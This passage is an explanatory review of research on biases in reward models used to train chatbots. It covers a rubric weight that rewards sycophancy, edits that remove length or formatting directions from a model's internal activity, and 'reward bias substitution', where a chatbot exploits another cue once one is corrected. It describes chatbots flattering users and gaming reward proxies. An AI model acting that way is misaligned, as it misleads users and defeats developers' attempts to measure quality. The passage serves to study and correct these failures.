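The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet Gemma's rankings produced a positive weight for it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. In a rubric reward, an incentive like Gemma's is visible as a single number with the wrong sign, whereas in an ordinary reward model it would be spread over millions of parameters and might go unnoticed.

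The positive weight doesn't prove that Gemma favours flattery, because the item scores contain errors and sycophantic answers may be better in some way that the other 88 items measure poorly. The weight would then be an example of proxy reliance. Training on this reward would encourage sycophancy in either case.

The sycophancy item is meant to distinguish flattery from deserved praise. A grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer, and scores how far the original answer had shifted from the new one towards what the user wanted to hear. Gaebler and colleagues added a penalty for this shift and for shifting away from the user's opinion. They then picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt from a fixed set and trained the chatbot on those answers.

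To test the result, they asked each chatbot to rate the same text out of five, once for a user who said they liked it and once for a user who said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three chatbots. The difference also shrank for written arguments, although training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. But it didn't disappear, partly because the grader sometimes gives the more sycophantic answer the lower sycophancy score.

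A broader safeguard is to fix the sign of each weight in advance. The team refitted the rewards so that the rankings still determined the size of each weight, but desirable behaviour could not receive a negative weight, nor undesirable behaviour a positive one. Only two items on political arguments were left free. The results were similar. But although the constraint holds a weight at zero when it would otherwise have the wrong sign, the pattern in the rankings that produced that sign remains, and the fit may assign part of it to a related item.

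A rubric can also keep a model from learning a bias by leaving out the information required to learn it. In the rubric used by Gaebler and colleagues, one item measures whether an answer treats comparable people differently, but no item records which sex benefits. They relabelled a growing share of job recommendations so that the stereotypical job won. Conventional reward models learned the bias, and chatbots trained on the answers these models selected gave more stereotypical recommendations for jobs and also for films, which were not part of the training. With rubric rewards, the share of stereotypical recommendations changed little.

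The setup of the comparison somewhat favours the rubric. The team fitted the rubric's weights to 200 job rankings and about 600 unaltered rankings on other subjects, but trained the conventional models further on 400 job pairs alone. The rubric's advantage is still plausible, because without information about which sex benefits, a reward can favour one sex only indirectly, through other items that correlate with stereotypical choices.

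Leaving out information keeps a predictor from using good reasons as well as bad ones. If no item covers gentleness, for example, the reward model can't directly learn that labellers prefer gentle answers for bereaved users.

### Editing a finished reward model

Many developers use reward models that someone else has trained, and retraining them takes data and computing power. Fein and colleagues alter the model's internal calculations instead. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. To find a direction for length, they average h over long correct answers and subtract the average over short correct answers to the same questions. Scaling the result to a length of 1 gives the direction p. They then replace h with

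h − α(p·h)p,

where p·h measures how far h extends in that direction. Setting α to 1 removes this component completely.

On school mathematics problems, the edit reduced the effect of padding on accuracy, both in the older model that favoured long answers and in newer ones that penalised them. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each problem, the average strength of the correlation between length and score among answers to the same problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Similar edits reduced the penalty for hedging and, in three of the five models, the preference for certain answer positions. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell by less than one point.

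Removing a direction completely can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favoured high-confidence labels on correct answers and low-confidence labels on wrong ones. For one Skywork model, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between favoured confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged.

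The method did not fix sycophancy. Edits that reduced agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems. If a reward model represents both kinds of agreement in much the same way, removing one direction can't reduce one kind without reducing the other.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, made more selective edits with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features match something recognisable, such as the asterisks that mark bold text. Sun and colleagues compared 500 answers with and without Markdown, the markup chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. They found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

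They tested six reward models on pairs with a correct and an incorrect answer. The table gives average accuracy.

| Formatting of the two answers | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer has more | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Both have the same | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Incorrect answer has more | 46.2% | 53.5% |

A reward model that ignored formatting should perform about equally well in all three rows. The gap between the first and last rows fell from 41.9 to 29.5 points, so the edit removed less than a third of it. Other differences in style may explain some of the remaining gap.

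Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the model's activity. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60% (chance is 50%), and they conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features. That conclusion is too strong, because Fein and colleagues got good results without them. Fein and colleagues' edit removes only as much of a direction as an answer contains, while Sun and colleagues subtracted the same amount from every answer, formatted or not. In two models, the fixed subtraction mostly reversed the preference for formatting. One Skywork model's accuracy rose from 47% to 82% when the incorrect answer had more formatting, but fell from 89% to 21% when the correct answer did.

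Formatting features found in one reward model also affected others built on the same language model, but sometimes with a large loss of overall accuracy. In a model called Tulu, features taken from Skywork raised accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% when the incorrect answer had more formatting, but lowered overall accuracy from 66.5% to 60.0%.

### Corrections that strengthen another cue

The main objection to correcting cues one at a time is that a chatbot trained on the corrected reward may exploit a different cue. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. For example, their length penalty made a chatbot more confident and less accurate. They identify two conditions for substitution: the cues carry some information about quality, and they correlate with one another.

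A small example shows why the correlation matters. Take the idealised form of reinforcement learning that weights each answer's probability by e^(βr), with a pressure of β = 1. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed in the chatbot's answers, with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of ρ. If the reward gives length a weight of 0.4 and confidence a weight of 0.3, training raises average confidence by

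0.3 + 0.4ρ.

The second term appears because rewarding length also rewards whatever correlates with length. If the developer removes the reward for length, only the 0.3 remains.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Rise in confidence before the correction | Rise after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Hedging takes words, so longer answers may sound less confident. The correlation between length and confidence is then negative, as in the first row, and the correction triples the rise in confidence although the weight on confidence hasn't changed. When the correlation is positive, the same correction makes the chatbot less confident than it would otherwise have become. A fixed set of test answers can't show which will happen, because the outcome depends on the correlation in the answers of the chatbot being trained.

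Lamparth and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers but a different chatbot in each. In the first, the correction improves quality without shifting other cues. In the second, it improves quality but also shifts another cue. In the third, it shifts another cue without improving quality, and in the fourth, it lowers quality without shifting other cues. Any score calculated from the test answers is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

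They also re-tested a length correction that Zeyu Huang and colleagues published in 2025. Across answers to all prompts, it reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and among those, all four leading reward models now gave longer answers lower scores. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Fein and colleagues' edit did better and still improved the selected answers for four of five reward models.

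Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five lowered quality in at least one setting. Twelve others improved quality after optimisation, but their developers did not report the effects on other relevant cues. Substitution could therefore have gone unnoticed, but the survey does not measure how often it happened.

Direct evidence of substitution is still limited. The length experiment used one small chatbot and one reward model, and it doesn't show that greater confidence caused the loss of accuracy, since having to be brief may have hurt the answers in other ways. Sycophancy did not change significantly, although the team had reason to expect shorter answers to be more sycophantic. Among 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side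 were about 125 characters shorter.

Gaebler and colleagues found that changing the weight on political arguments left the harmfulness of answers fairly stable, which suggests that correcting one weight can leave other behaviour largely unchanged. However, their chatbots learned from fixed sets of candidate answers, so they had little opportunity to find new ways of raising the score. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that, under stronger optimisation, chatbots might raise their scores through behaviour that the rubric omits.

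Lamparth and colleagues propose testing a corrected reward model in use. A developer would briefly train a chatbot with it, or use it to select the best of many answers, and do the same with the uncorrected model. The developer would then compare the resulting answers for quality, length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeat the test with a second chatbot from a different model family.

The main results for added pairs, ties and sparse features come from ranking existing answers, so they don't meet this standard. Fein and colleagues' best-of-64 test and Gaebler and colleagues' trained chatbots come closer. Even the full test can rule out substitution only among cues the developer measures, so it would miss a cue as unexpected as defendants' grooming.
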